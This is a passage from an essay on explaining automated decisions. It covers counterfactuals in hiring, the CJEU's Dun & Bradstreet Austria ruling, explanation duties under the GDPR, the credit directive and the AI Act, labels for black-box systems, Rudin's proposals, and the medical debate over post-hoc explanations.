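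A counterfactual explanation sometimes supports only part of a challenge to a decision. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and sued for discrimination after companies rejected him for low-skill service jobs based on personality tests. It would have helped him to show that a better test result would have got him an interview, but that counterfactual covers only how the companies used the test. He would also have had to show that his illness caused the poor result and was not relevant to the work.

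The applicant also needs the right counterfactual. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a candidate named Kenji would have been hired if he had had one more year of experience, or if he had been white. An explanation program that looks for the smallest change might report only the missing experience. That would help him with his next application but hide his grounds for contesting this rejection. Anti-discrimination law mostly protects characteristics that people can't easily change, so a program designed to give practical advice will tend to leave them out.

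Bordt et al. (2022) point out that when someone asks for an explanation, the people giving and receiving it usually have opposing interests. They conclude that post-hoc explanation methods are unsuitable for meeting the legal duties that many researchers want to use them for, because the provider can manipulate the explanation.

Requiring the employer to report every relevant counterfactual would be difficult. A woman who is not white might still be rejected if she were white, or if she were a man, but get an interview if she were a white man. Testing each characteristic separately would miss this, so the employer would have to test combinations. Five characteristics with one alternative each give 31 combinations, and ten give 1,023.

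Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people test a limited number of counterfactuals of their own. Freiesleben and colleagues also recommend such access but acknowledge that it may expose a company's proprietary information. Kenji could change the race entered in his application and see whether the result changed, without relying on the employer to pick the right explanation. He would still need some idea of what to test. If the model infers race from postal codes or school names, changing only the entry for race might not change the result.

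Even with a complete set of tests, Kenji would not know why the employer considers its criteria acceptable. In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolarova and Schmude (2025) argue that affected people need these reasons, in a form they can challenge, to judge an outcome and decide how to contest it. An employer that requires a personality test would have to explain how the test relates to the job, and an applicant like Behm could then respond with his record from earlier jobs.

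## What does the law require when a decision is hard to explain?

People who want to contest a decision usually need an explanation from the organisation that made it, which may not want to give one. EU law entitles them to an explanation in many cases. The leading judgment on what that explanation must contain concerns a phone contract that would have cost 10 euros a month.

### The ten-euro phone contract

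A mobile phone operator in Austria turned down a customer, known in the court papers as CK, because an automated assessment by the scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she was not creditworthy. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet Austria to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that it did not have to disclose any more because the information was a trade secret.

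The company had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), it had also sent her a score that made her look like a very good credit risk, so she could not tell why anyone doubted that she could pay 10 euros a month. In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that the company had breached the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The ruling became final, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the company had done enough, even though it had told CK nothing new since the ruling.

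CK sued again, and the administrative court in Vienna asked an expert what the company had to disclose. The expert listed the data about CK, the formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. The expert also wanted CK to have a list of scores the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so she could check the company's account. In 2022 the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether the GDPR requires that much.

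The CJEU paused the case until it had decided SCHUFA (C-634/21), a case about a German credit agency. The GDPR's duty to explain applies mainly to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. A scoring company could say that it only calculates a number and its client decides, while the client could say that it doesn't know how the number was calculated. The CJEU closed this gap in December 2023. According to *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026), producing a score counts as an automated decision if the client "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract. A scoring company can therefore owe an explanation to someone who was never its customer.

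### A formula is not an explanation

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Scholars long disagreed about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. On 27 February 2025, the CJEU held that it does, and that the right covers both how the system works and the result it produced. The court reasoned that the rule is meant to help people use their rights to express their point of view and contest an automated decision, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons for it.

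The company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and in plain language. Sending a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation is not enough, because the person could not be expected to follow either. The Court added that the complexity of a system does not release a company from this duty.

This leaves little room for the exception in the 2019 guidelines for outputs that cannot be explained. But the Court asks for much less than a full account of the model. For a credit profile like CK's, it suggested that a national court could accept a statement of how much the result would have changed with different data. A lender can work this out for any model it can run, including a black box.

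In the loan example, the customer's letter said that the lender would have approved her if she had earned £30,000 or owed no more than £11,000. That is close to what the judges described. The explanation must let her understand which of her data the company used and, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025), "how they have been used". A letter that mentioned only the debt would be riskier, because she could not learn from it that her income had counted too.

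The words "actually applied" also make faithfulness a legal requirement. If the real assessment of CK differed from the one based on "equal weighting", the company has to explain how it reached the real one. The same reasoning should apply to a lender that sends customers the output of an unfaithful explanation program, since the lender would be describing a procedure it did not use.

Some national courts had accepted less. Górski reports that an Amsterdam appeal court and Austria's Federal Administrative Court had each considered disclosure of the weights a system gives to factors across all cases to be enough. This is hard to reconcile with a right to an explanation of one's own result, since a model that gives income the most weight in general may still refuse a particular applicant because of her credit history.

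### Trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people access to information about themselves if it would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule. A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see, but the person should not be refused all information.

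The expert's list of other people's scores would go through the same procedure. CK might never see it, but a judge could use it to check the company's account. The Vienna court had worried that the right would be worthless if companies could give false information without anyone noticing. The CJEU's answer relies on officials for much of the checking, which works once an authority has taken up the case. CK had an unusually good reason to be suspicious, because her score contradicted the refusal, but someone who receives a plausible false explanation has no such clue.

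Enforcement is also slow, and few people would persist for years, as CK did, over a contract worth 10 euros a month. The CJEU's judgment came more than five years after the ruling CK was trying to enforce. It did not end the dispute, because the CJEU only interprets EU law and leaves the decision to the national court.

### Three rights in EU law

Two newer EU laws cover decisions that the GDPR may miss. *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), the revised Consumer Credit Directive, applies to loans and other consumer credit. Article 86 of the AI Act applies to AI systems in the sensitive fields listed in Annex III, such as employment, education and access to essential services.

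| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | An assessment of creditworthiness that involves automated processing of personal data | A decision based on the output of a high-risk system in Annex III, with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights |
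| Who must explain | Whoever controls the data processing, which may be a scoring company | The lender | The deployer |
| Content | Meaningful information about the logic, its significance and the expected consequences | A clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision | Clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |
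| Related rights | To get human intervention, give one's view and contest the decision | To give one's view and ask for a review | None in the article itself |

The difference between the triggers matters most when a person takes part in the decision. Suppose a loan officer reads the model's output, reviews the customer's file and then refuses the loan. If the officer really weighed the case, the decision was not solely automated, and the GDPR right probably does not apply. The credit directive still covers the customer because the assessment involved automated processing. Górski regards this lower threshold as one of the directive's main improvements.

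The customer has to ask for the explanation, but the lender must tell her that she can ask. When it rejects her, it must also tell her that it used automated processing and how to contest the decision.

The directive also regulates how lenders reach their decisions. They must assess people on their income, expenses and other financial circumstances. They may not use information from social networks or sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin, and they may not rely on credit history alone. Svea Ekonomi's method, which ignored the Finnish applicant's income, would not meet this standard however well the company explained it.

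Article 86 of the AI Act applies only to the extent that no other EU law provides the same right. Górski concludes that the directive therefore applies instead in credit scoring. By the same logic, the GDPR applies instead when a decision is solely automated. Article 86 would then mainly cover decisions outside consumer credit in which a person takes part, such as when a recruiter rejects an applicant after seeing a program's ranking. The recruiter's employer would have to explain the ranking's role and the main reasons for the rejection, not just describe the program.

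### When the newer rights apply

*Directive (EU) 2023/2225 Article 48* (2023) required European Union member states to pass national laws on consumer credit by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026. Jornal Económico's *Bruxelas dá dois meses a Portugal e outros 15 membros para transpôr* (2026) reports that on 1 October the European Commission gave 16 countries that were late two more months to act. Spain then missed the November 2026 date too, according to Qué!'s *Ley de crédito al consumo* (2026). A directive cannot by itself impose duties on a private lender, so until Spain passes its law, a refused borrower there has to rely on the GDPR and existing Spanish rules.

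The law is less clear under the AI Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), most of the Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, but the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU published in July 2026, postponed the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain the main rules on high-risk systems. For systems in Annex III, these sections now apply from 2 December 2027.

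Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the postponement does not cover it. A rejected job applicant could argue that she has had a right to an explanation since August. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, is in the postponed part, so the employer could reply that no system in Annex III legally counts as high-risk until December 2027.

The employer probably has the better argument. A system listed in Annex III is not always high-risk, because Article 6 exempts those that pose no significant risk. Nobody can therefore apply Article 86 properly without Article 6. The provider's duty to give deployers instructions for interpreting the output is also in the postponed part. On the applicant's reading, employers would have to explain systems more than a year before their suppliers had to help them understand the output.

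In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the GDPR. One would let organisations refuse access requests from people who abuse that right for purposes other than protecting their data. Depending on how courts interpret "abuse", a lender might use this to refuse a customer who wants an explanation to prepare a discrimination claim. Another change would state that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. That would make it easier for companies to automate decisions, so the right to an explanation would matter to more people.

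### The United States, South Korea and the United Kingdom

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation require a lender that refuses credit to state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she may ask for them. The lender does not have to explain how its system works, but it may not simply say that she failed to reach the required score or did not meet its internal standards. The duty is the same whether a loan officer, a points score or a neural network made the decision, so there is no need to establish how automated it was.

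The reasons can be short, such as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". The lender does not have to say how much each reason counted or what would have changed the result. The official commentary on the regulation says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help.

For credit scores, the commentary describes two acceptable ways to pick the reasons. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or below the average of all applicants. The choice can change the answer:

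| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 10 | 25 (gap of 15) | 20 (gap of 10) |
| Debt | 12 | 22 (gap of 10) | 30 (gap of 18) |

One lender would list income first and the other would list debt first, even though both use the same scores and comply with the law. Merrick and Taly found the same problem in Shapley values, which also depend on the choice of reference applicant.

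In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that administers these rules, said in a circular that lenders cannot use the complexity of their models as an excuse for not giving reasons. The agency could withdraw the circular without changing the law, because the duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute and the regulation, and neither makes an exception for complex models. A lender that cannot identify the principal reasons for its decision therefore cannot comply.

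American law is much less demanding in some areas where the stakes are higher, and a criminal defendant may learn less about a score used at sentencing than a refused borrower learns about her loan. In *Loomis v. Wisconsin* (2016), the state's highest court let judges consider COMPAS scores at sentencing even though the method was a trade secret. Górski notes that the courts accepted this because the decision had a separate rationale.

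South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is closer to the exception in the 2019 European guidelines. Under the Act, affected people should be able to get a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria and principles behind an AI system's final result, as far as this is technically and reasonably possible. Its stricter rules for "high-impact" AI, which includes loan screening and hiring, contain a similar limit. The CJEU does not accept complexity as an excuse, but how much the two approaches differ in practice depends on how Korean authorities interpret "possible".

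The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 widens the circumstances in which organisations can make significant decisions without human involvement. They must still tell people about these decisions and let them respond, get human intervention and contest the result. The ICO's draft advice on automated decisions covers these safeguards.

### Do the common methods meet these duties?

None of these laws specifies an explanation method, so a lender has to judge whether SHAP, LIME or a counterfactual search would satisfy them. Sovrano and colleagues tried to determine this for the AI Act. They picked ten methods, each discussed in at least ten of 30 recent surveys, and rated each method from 1 to 5 on several properties. A legal expert on the team decided which properties each article of the Act requires.

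For Article 86, they concluded that an explanation must name only factors that influenced the output, must not leave out relevant ones, must stay stable when the input changes slightly, and must be short. They counted resistance to manipulation as half a requirement. They did not require a complete account of the model's reasoning, since the article asks only for the "main elements" of the decision. The score for a method is

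(faithfulness + robustness + brevity) / 3,

where each part is the weighted average of the relevant ratings, divided by 5. Their ratings give these results for five of the methods:

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Score for Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP (short rules guided by SHAP) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
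| DiCE (counterfactuals) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP's lead depends on its perfect marks for faithfulness, which Sovrano and colleagues gave only to exact Shapley values. With 3 out of 5 on both faithfulness ratings, SHAP would score 0.67 and fall just behind Anchors. Those lower ratings would be defensible, because SHAP predicted the effects of small changes poorly in Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments. Sovrano and colleagues found that the ranking stays the same under moderate changes to the legal weights, but they did not vary the ratings. They warn that a high score does not prove compliance.

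The ranking also does not apply under the GDPR, because counterfactuals, unlike Shapley values, provide the information that the CJEU suggested. DiCE scores lower because it is unstable, but a lender can avoid this instability by testing a fixed list of changes instead of searching at random.

In *How should AI decisions be explained?* (2024), Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and colleagues compared several areas of European law, including data protection and product liability. They found that each area requires explanations to have different properties, and that current methods do not fully provide them, particularly because nobody can be sure how correct an explanation is. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues asked legal experts what they expect from explanations under the GDPR. The areas they mark for further legal discussion include how much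 transparency is enough, how to contest an explanation, and how the parties involved relate to one another.

### Explaining a model that somebody else built

The organisation that owes the explanation may not have the information it needs to give one. Under the credit directive, the lender has to explain the assessment even if it bought the score from another company. Górski points out that firms which share responsibility for a model may not know how it works outside their own part, because of technical problems, poor communication or trade secrecy. If the lender relied heavily on the score, the GDPR lets the customer ask the scoring company for an explanation too, but the lender still has to give its own.

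If its supplier lets it submit altered applications, a lender in this position can still test what would have changed the result without seeing the model. But if the supplier has replaced the model since the refusal, the results apply only to the new model, and the lender cannot say what procedure it "actually applied". The credit directive requires lenders to document their assessment procedures and the information they used about each customer, but it does not expressly require anyone to keep the old version of the model.

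The AI Act should eventually help, because its postponed rules will require providers of high-risk systems to prepare technical documentation and tell deployers about a system's capabilities and limits. But general instructions cannot explain why the system refused a particular customer. The lender needs a contract under which the supplier keeps old versions of the system and reruns past cases on request. Without one, the lender may not discover that it cannot explain a refusal until the customer asks.

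## What follows when a system is marked as a black box?

A lender that cannot explain a refusal could admit this and describe its system as a black box. Most official guidance then only recommends other safeguards, but in a few areas of law organisations are not allowed to let such a system make the decision, or to use it at all.

### A category without a label

For black boxes, the expert group's 2019 guidelines suggested traceability, auditability and open communication about what the system can do, provided that the system as a whole respects fundamental rights. They did not create a label for these systems, or say who decides whether a system is a black box or whether anyone has to tell the people affected. *Explaining the black box* reads the passage as allowing an audit to replace an explanation to users. A refused borrower would gain little from that substitution, because only the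 auditor would learn about the system.

In July 2020 the group turned the guidelines into a questionnaire for developers and deployers, the *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020). It repeats the passage on black boxes, followed by two questions: whether the organisation has explained the system's decisions to users, and whether it continuously surveys them to see if they understand. Neither question covers whether the system is a black box or which outputs nobody can explain, and no other question does either. A developer who answers no to both doesn't have to tell anyone, because the results are the organisation's own assessment, meant only to help it find areas to improve, according to Insight Centre's *How to complete ALTAI*, a guide to the online version.

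Canada comes closer to publicly marking systems as black boxes. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, a government directive requires departments to complete and release an assessment of around 80 questions, and the answers determine the project's impact level. In published assessments, departments have had to answer whether the algorithm is a trade secret and, separately, whether its process will be difficult to interpret or explain. Because these questions correspond to the two kinds of black box, readers can see which kind a department has reported.

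Answers in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* feed into a score and do not produce a warning. The tool counts audit trails, system-generated reasons and an appeals process as mitigation, so two projects could end up at the same impact level even though only one uses a black box.

The duty to explain an algorithm remains even after someone admits that it is hard to explain. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning project in employment insurance allow decisions without direct human involvement, but require the department to publish a meaningful explanation of common results. The explanation must cover the input data, the criteria and operations the system applies to them, and the principal factors behind a decision, so a department that cannot identify those factors cannot comply.

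No standard black-box label seems to be in general use. The 2020 edition of Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework suggests that organisations document how repeatable a system's results are when it isn't practical to explain them. Model cards, the fact sheets that many developers publish with their models, follow a 2019 proposal by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues. The proposal's headings include intended use, test results and caveats, but none covers whether anyone can explain the outputs.

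### What the substitute measures can show

Each of the recommended measures can reveal some faults in a system that nobody understands, but not the same ones.

Traceability means keeping records that let someone retrace a decision. The ALTAI questions cover whether an organisation can identify the data behind a decision, the model or rules that led to it, and the output. The lender's log could show a customer that the model used the wrong figure for her debt, or that the lender ran an outdated version. It will not show why income and debt together raised her risk to 40%.

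The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows how much people can lose without such records. The tax authority used a learning algorithm that disproportionately flagged people with a migration background, and wrongly accused families went bankrupt. When some of them challenged the system, officials said they could not access its inputs. A log would have given the families something to check, even though it would not have made the algorithm understandable.

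Auditability means that someone independent can test the system on many cases. Suppose an auditor picks approved customers whose predicted risk of default was 15%. In group A, 15% of them later defaulted, but in group B only 9% did. The model overestimates the risk of people in group B, so it has probably refused some whom the lender would have wanted to approve. The auditor can discover this without looking inside the model, but needs enough cases. With 200 customers in each group, chance typically shifts the difference by about 3 percentage points, so a gap of 6 points is weak evidence. With 2,000 in each group, the typical shift is about 1 point.

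The auditor cannot check refusals in the same way, because nobody knows whether a refused customer would have repaid. To find out, the lender would have to approve a small random sample of the people its model rejects and see whether they repay. An audit like this can show that the model treats a group unfairly, but not which members it wronged.

In the ALTAI questions, open communication includes telling users about a system's purpose, criteria and limitations, such as its error rate. If a hospital knows that a program misses 5% of fractures in adults and 20% in children, it can have a doctor read every child's X-ray again, without needing to know how the program works. An average for all patients would have hidden the higher miss rate in children, so a single accuracy figure is a poor substitute for an explanation.

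Repeatability is the easiest to test, since the lender only has to submit the same application several times. If a language model refuses it seven times and approves it three times, the customer's result depended partly on luck. But this test can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

None of these measures gives a person the reasons for her own result, which she may need in order to contest it. Some organizations therefore can't rely on them alone. For example, a lender covered by the EU Court's ruling on CK's phone contract has to provide an explanation as well as the logs and audits.

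### Rules that turn on the classification

In decision 2018-765 DC of June 2018, the French Constitutional Council reviewed a law that let public authorities make more decisions about individuals by algorithm alone. The law's opponents argued that if an algorithm could revise its own rules, the authority would not know what rules it had applied. The Council upheld the law but required authorities to control the algorithm and any changes to it well enough to explain to the person, in detail and in an intelligible form, how it was applied to their case. It concluded that an authority cannot base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

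An authority also may not decide by an algorithm alone if it cannot disclose how the algorithm works in principle without revealing a protected secret. An official who hears an administrative appeal may not rely on the algorithm alone either, and a judge can demand information about it. A French authority therefore gains nothing by calling its system a black box, because it would lose the right to automate the decision. It could still use the system to advise an official. The ruling does not cover private lenders.

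Four years later, the Court of Justice of the European Union applied similar reasoning to air travel in its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022). The case concerns a directive under which national police units systematically process airline passengers' booking data to detect terrorism and serious crime. The units compare the data with criteria set in advance, which might pick out people who fly on a route popular with drug traffickers, book at the last moment and pay cash.

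The Court upheld a narrowed version of the directive. It held that criteria cannot count as "pre-determined" if a self-learning system can change the assessment without human intervention or review. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* quotes the judgment as including changes to the criteria and their weighting. The Court added that, because AI is opaque, it might be impossible to understand why a program had flagged a particular passenger.

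The reason for a match matters because most matches may be wrong. Suppose 100 of a million passengers are involved in serious crime, and a program flags 90 of them along with 0.1% of everyone else. About 1,000 of the roughly 1,090 people flagged will be innocent. The directive requires an official to review each match individually. An official who knows that the program flagged someone for a late booking and a cash payment can look for an innocent explanation of those facts, but one who sees only the word "match" has to investigate from scratch.

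Lawyers disagree about how much the Court prohibited. Rotenberg (2022) reads the judgment as prohibiting machine learning techniques. Janneke Gerards, in Verfassungsblog's *Machine learning and profiling in the PNR system* (2023), finds it ambiguous but thinks it seems to permit machine learning under very strict conditions.

They can disagree because self-learning and opacity are different properties. A neural network that engineers train once and then freeze never changes its own criteria, but it may be too complicated for anyone to say why it flagged a passenger. A short points score that adjusts its weights every night changes without review, but anyone can read the current version. The Court's explicit ban covers the points score, but only its remark about opacity applies to the frozen network. The French ruling has the same gap, though the Council partly fills it by requiring a detailed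 explanation, which an authority would also have to give for a frozen network.

Neither ruling forbids systems that change under human supervision, and supervision is harder when the system is a black box. A reviewer can see that a new version of a points score doubles the weight for cash payments, but learns little from the millions of altered weights in a new version of a network. She can run both versions of the network on the same 100,000 past bookings and examine the passengers whose result changed, though she may miss a change that affects only unusual cases.

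A ban also has drawbacks. Gerards points out that an algorithm that cannot adapt to new data soon becomes less relevant, and that officials who set criteria from experience may rely on stereotypes. Their judgements are not necessarily more transparent than a program's. She considers the Court's procedural safeguards more useful than its preference for human involvement. These safeguards include documenting the processing so that others can check that it is lawful, and letting courts and supervisory authorities examine the criteria and the programs.

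### Rudin's proposed rules for sellers

The French and European rulings restrict the organisations that use black boxes. Rudin is more concerned with the companies that sell them, because they profit from a secret model but are not necessarily responsible for the quality of each prediction. If a typing error in a complicated risk score lengthens someone's sentence, the prisoner may suffer for years while the company is unaffected.

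She suggests two rules. The first would forbid deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Selling one anyway could count as false advertising. The second, weaker rule would allow the black box but require the organisation introducing it to report how accurate interpretable models are.

| | Ban when an equally good interpretable model exists | Duty to report |
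|---|---|---|
| What the seller has to show | That a serious search found no interpretable model as accurate | How accurate interpretable models were on the same task |
| If the models perform equally well | Nobody may deploy the black box | The buyer decides |
| Easiest way to evade the rule | Define "interpretable" so narrowly that no good model qualifies | Report only a weak interpretable model |

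Under the ban, a seller could never prove that no suitable model exists. It could only describe which models it tried and how they performed, and a critic could refute its claim by finding one suitable model. The rule would therefore work best if critics could test their own models on the seller's data. Since the data may include medical or financial records, a regulator might have to hold the data and run the tests.

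Somebody also has to define "equally well", and many close disputes would depend on who has the burden of proof. Suppose a black box is right in 90.0% of 10,000 test cases and a points score in 89.6%, and they disagree on 500 cases. Allowing for chance, the black box's true lead is probably between zero and 0.8 percentage points. The black box is forbidden if the law treats models as equal until the seller proves a difference, or if it disregards differences of less than one point. But if critics have to prove that the models are within half a point of each other, the seller can keep its product on the market.

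COMPAS is Rudin's clearest candidate for a ban because the list of three rules did so well against it. But if Rudin is right that COMPAS is secret but not complicated, its owner might be able to comply just by publishing the formula, which would destroy most of its commercial value. Rudin suggests that developers could instead receive a lump sum for an interpretable model and release it to the public. She acknowledges that too broad a ban could discourage companies from working on problems where machine learning would benefit society.

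The duty to report is easier to enforce, since an inspector can see whether a report exists. It would also force companies to try interpretable methods at least once. Rudin expects them to do so carefully because critics could otherwise attack the results. But a company selling a black box has a reason to make the interpretable models look bad. On a task like Elhadri and colleagues' car ratings, it could report logistic regression but not the far better decision tree, and appear to have a very strong case for its black box. To prevent this, the rule would need to specify several kinds of interpretable model, or have someone other than the seller build them.

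A report also helps only if the buyer cares about the result. During the California wildfires of 2018, Google used a secret model from BreezoMeter that rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities, while other models rated it as dangerous and people found ash on their cars. Rudin notes that the US Environmental Protection Agency's free index would have given a reliable result. A published comparison might have persuaded Google to use that index, because its users were complaining. A court system that buys risk scores is under less pressure, since defendants cannot choose another supplier. The ban is therefore more useful where the people harmed by mistakes have no influence over the purchase.

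### Should organisations mark black boxes?

A lender could mark its system as a black box even if no rule required it. If the lender can't faithfully explain the system's decisions, marking it would be more honest than sending customers a plausible letter that may be wrong. The mark would also warn loan officers not to treat a list of attributions as the model's reasons, and give auditors a reason to examine that system first.

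The main objection to marking systems as black boxes is that the mark can become an excuse, depending on its consequences. If marking a system frees the lender from explaining its decisions, the lender will want to mark systems that it could explain with some effort. If the mark means that a person has to take over the decision, as in France, an authority will be tempted to deny that its system is a black box and offer Shapley values as proof. When organisations classify their own systems, the errors will therefore predictably favour them, so an outsider has to check the classification.

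Marking a system as a black box can also make secrecy look like technical complexity. Almada (2023), in *Governing the Black Box of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that regulators who think of AI as a black box tend to focus on technical causes of opacity. He considers disclosure a precondition for useful explanations, not an alternative to them, because it leaves companies less room to manipulate what they tell people. If Svea Ekonomi had called its credit scoring a black box, customers might have imagined an inscrutable network when the decisions depended partly on an age limit. The two questions in the Canadian assessments make this kind of concealment harder.

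Deciding which models count as black boxes is also difficult. Rudin describes a spectrum from models whose variables people can understand jointly to models with only a light constraint, such as a score that must rise whenever a certain input rises. A lender's network might guarantee that more income never lowers a customer's score but be incomprehensible in every other respect. Calling this network a black box would obscure the guarantee, but it would be less misleading than calling the network interpretable.

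A system's correct classification can change as researchers learn to interpret more of a network. A lender may also replace its points score with a neural network, or the reverse, and forget to update its website. A mark without a date and a model version therefore soon becomes unreliable.

It is hard to predict how customers would react to being told that a decision cannot be explained. In the Dublin researchers' experiment on court rulings, some participants got no explanation, but nobody told them that one was impossible. Some people might take such a statement as a reason to appeal, while others might conclude that they had nothing to argue against.

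Most of these objections apply to a bare label and are weaker against a specific one. The lender could write: "We cannot describe how version 4 of our model combines its 300 inputs, because it is too complicated. We can show you the data we used and test whether a particular change would have altered your result. The best interpretable model we tried had an error rate 0.4 percentage points higher. We last reviewed this statement in December 2026." An auditor could check every sentence, and a customer would know what to ask for.

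## Are after-the-fact explanations good enough for high-stakes decisions?

A customer who reads such a statement may still conclude that the lender should not use a model it cannot explain. Rudin would agree. Some researchers would tell her to ask how thoroughly the lender has tested the model, while others think the lender owes her reasons whatever the tests show.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

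Rudin argues that organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, partly because after-the-fact explanations can be unfaithful to the model. Her other reason is that people who make these decisions often have to combine the model's output with information it lacks. COMPAS, for example, ignores how serious the current crime is, so judges have to allow for that themselves. Suppose two defendants have the same score, but one is charged with shoplifting and the other with armed robbery. A judge who assumes that the score covers the charge will treat them as equally dangerous. Even if she knows it doesn't, she has to guess how much weight to give the charge, because she can't see how the score weighs anything else.

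Rudin thinks many judges may not know about this gap. Anyone reading a published points score would notice it, but an after-the-fact list of the most important inputs would not reveal it, because the list would leave out a fact the model never received just as it would leave out one that made little difference.

She also objects that an explanation program is a second model for the organisation to maintain. If a doctor gets a strange explanation, the fault may be in the black box or in the explanation program, so somebody has to check both.

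Rudin accepts that some high-stakes decisions might need a black box, but she had not found such a case in her work on health care, criminal justice, energy and finance. Decisions based on medical images are the obvious candidate. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, point out that requiring interpretable models would mean giving up deep learning and whatever benefits it brings. This objection is strong where the inputs are scans or genetic sequences, but weak for loans, where good interpretable models lose little accuracy.

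A less accurate model may also do more good if doctors are more willing to use it. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* argues that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes, and that designers should take this into account. Suppose doctors working alone find 70 of 100 cases of a disease. A black box would find those 70 and 20 more, and an interpretable model would find those 70 and 16 more. If the doctors accept the black box's advice on half of its extra cases and the interpretable model's advice on 80% of its extra cases, they will find 80 cases with the black box and about 83 with the interpretable model.

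Those acceptance rates are invented, and a hospital would have to measure the real ones. Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity in medicine is a problem to the extent that it may prevent a model from working in new settings or prevent doctors from using it well. On that view, a readable model is justified only if it works better in new settings or helps doctors use it better.

### Testing instead of explaining

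Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and researchers are still unsure how lithium stabilises mood. Plausible theories, meanwhile, have misled doctors. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible because they had a convincing theory of how the disease spread, until trials showed that the theory was wrong.

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medical AI should be judged by its results too. According to Cheon's *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics* (2025), London thinks it is a mistake to put explanations ahead of reliability. If a program chosen for its readability misses a tumour that a more accurate one would have found, that choice harms the patient.

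Babic and colleagues add that explanations can do harm. They say a post-hoc explanation gives a doctor "ersatz understanding", because she may believe she knows how the program works when she has only read a plausible story about it. A doctor who knows that she doesn't understand a program has more reason to be careful. They compare medical AI to prescription drugs, which many doctors trust because a regulator has approved them, without knowing how the trials were designed.

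When they wrote, the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared most AI devices because they resembled devices already on the market, usually without requiring a clinical trial. Dropping explanations without adding trials would leave patients with neither. *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) also recommends thorough validation, both where a model was developed and elsewhere, and cautions against making explainability a requirement. Ghassemi still thinks auditors should use explanations to find a system's flaws and biases, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*.

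The tests have to include the people who use the program. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviews a trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4. They scored 76% with it and 74% without it, although the model alone scored 92%. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the result shows that an accurate program may do little to improve doctors' diagnoses. Sánchez also cites a sepsis warning system that hospitals were already using when outside researchers measured its AUC at only 0.63.

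*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) gives the best reply in favour of explanations. It cites an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the AI came with heat maps. The maps made them more likely to follow correct predictions and overrule wrong ones. Most experiments have not found such a benefit, so this result is weak evidence about explanations in general. But it reveals a gap in the argument for testing, because a hospital can test a program both with and without its explanations. If patients do better with the explanations, someone who cares only about results has no reason to leave them out, even if they are unfaithful.

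The asthma pattern in the pneumonia project is a harder case for the testers. They can fairly say that the network was right about patients who received the usual care, and that the mistake would have been using its predictions to decide who needed care. But a trial in which hospitals sent low-risk patients home would have revealed that mistake only after some patients with asthma had gone without intensive care, whereas a readable model revealed it without putting anyone at risk.

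### The Swedish mammography trial

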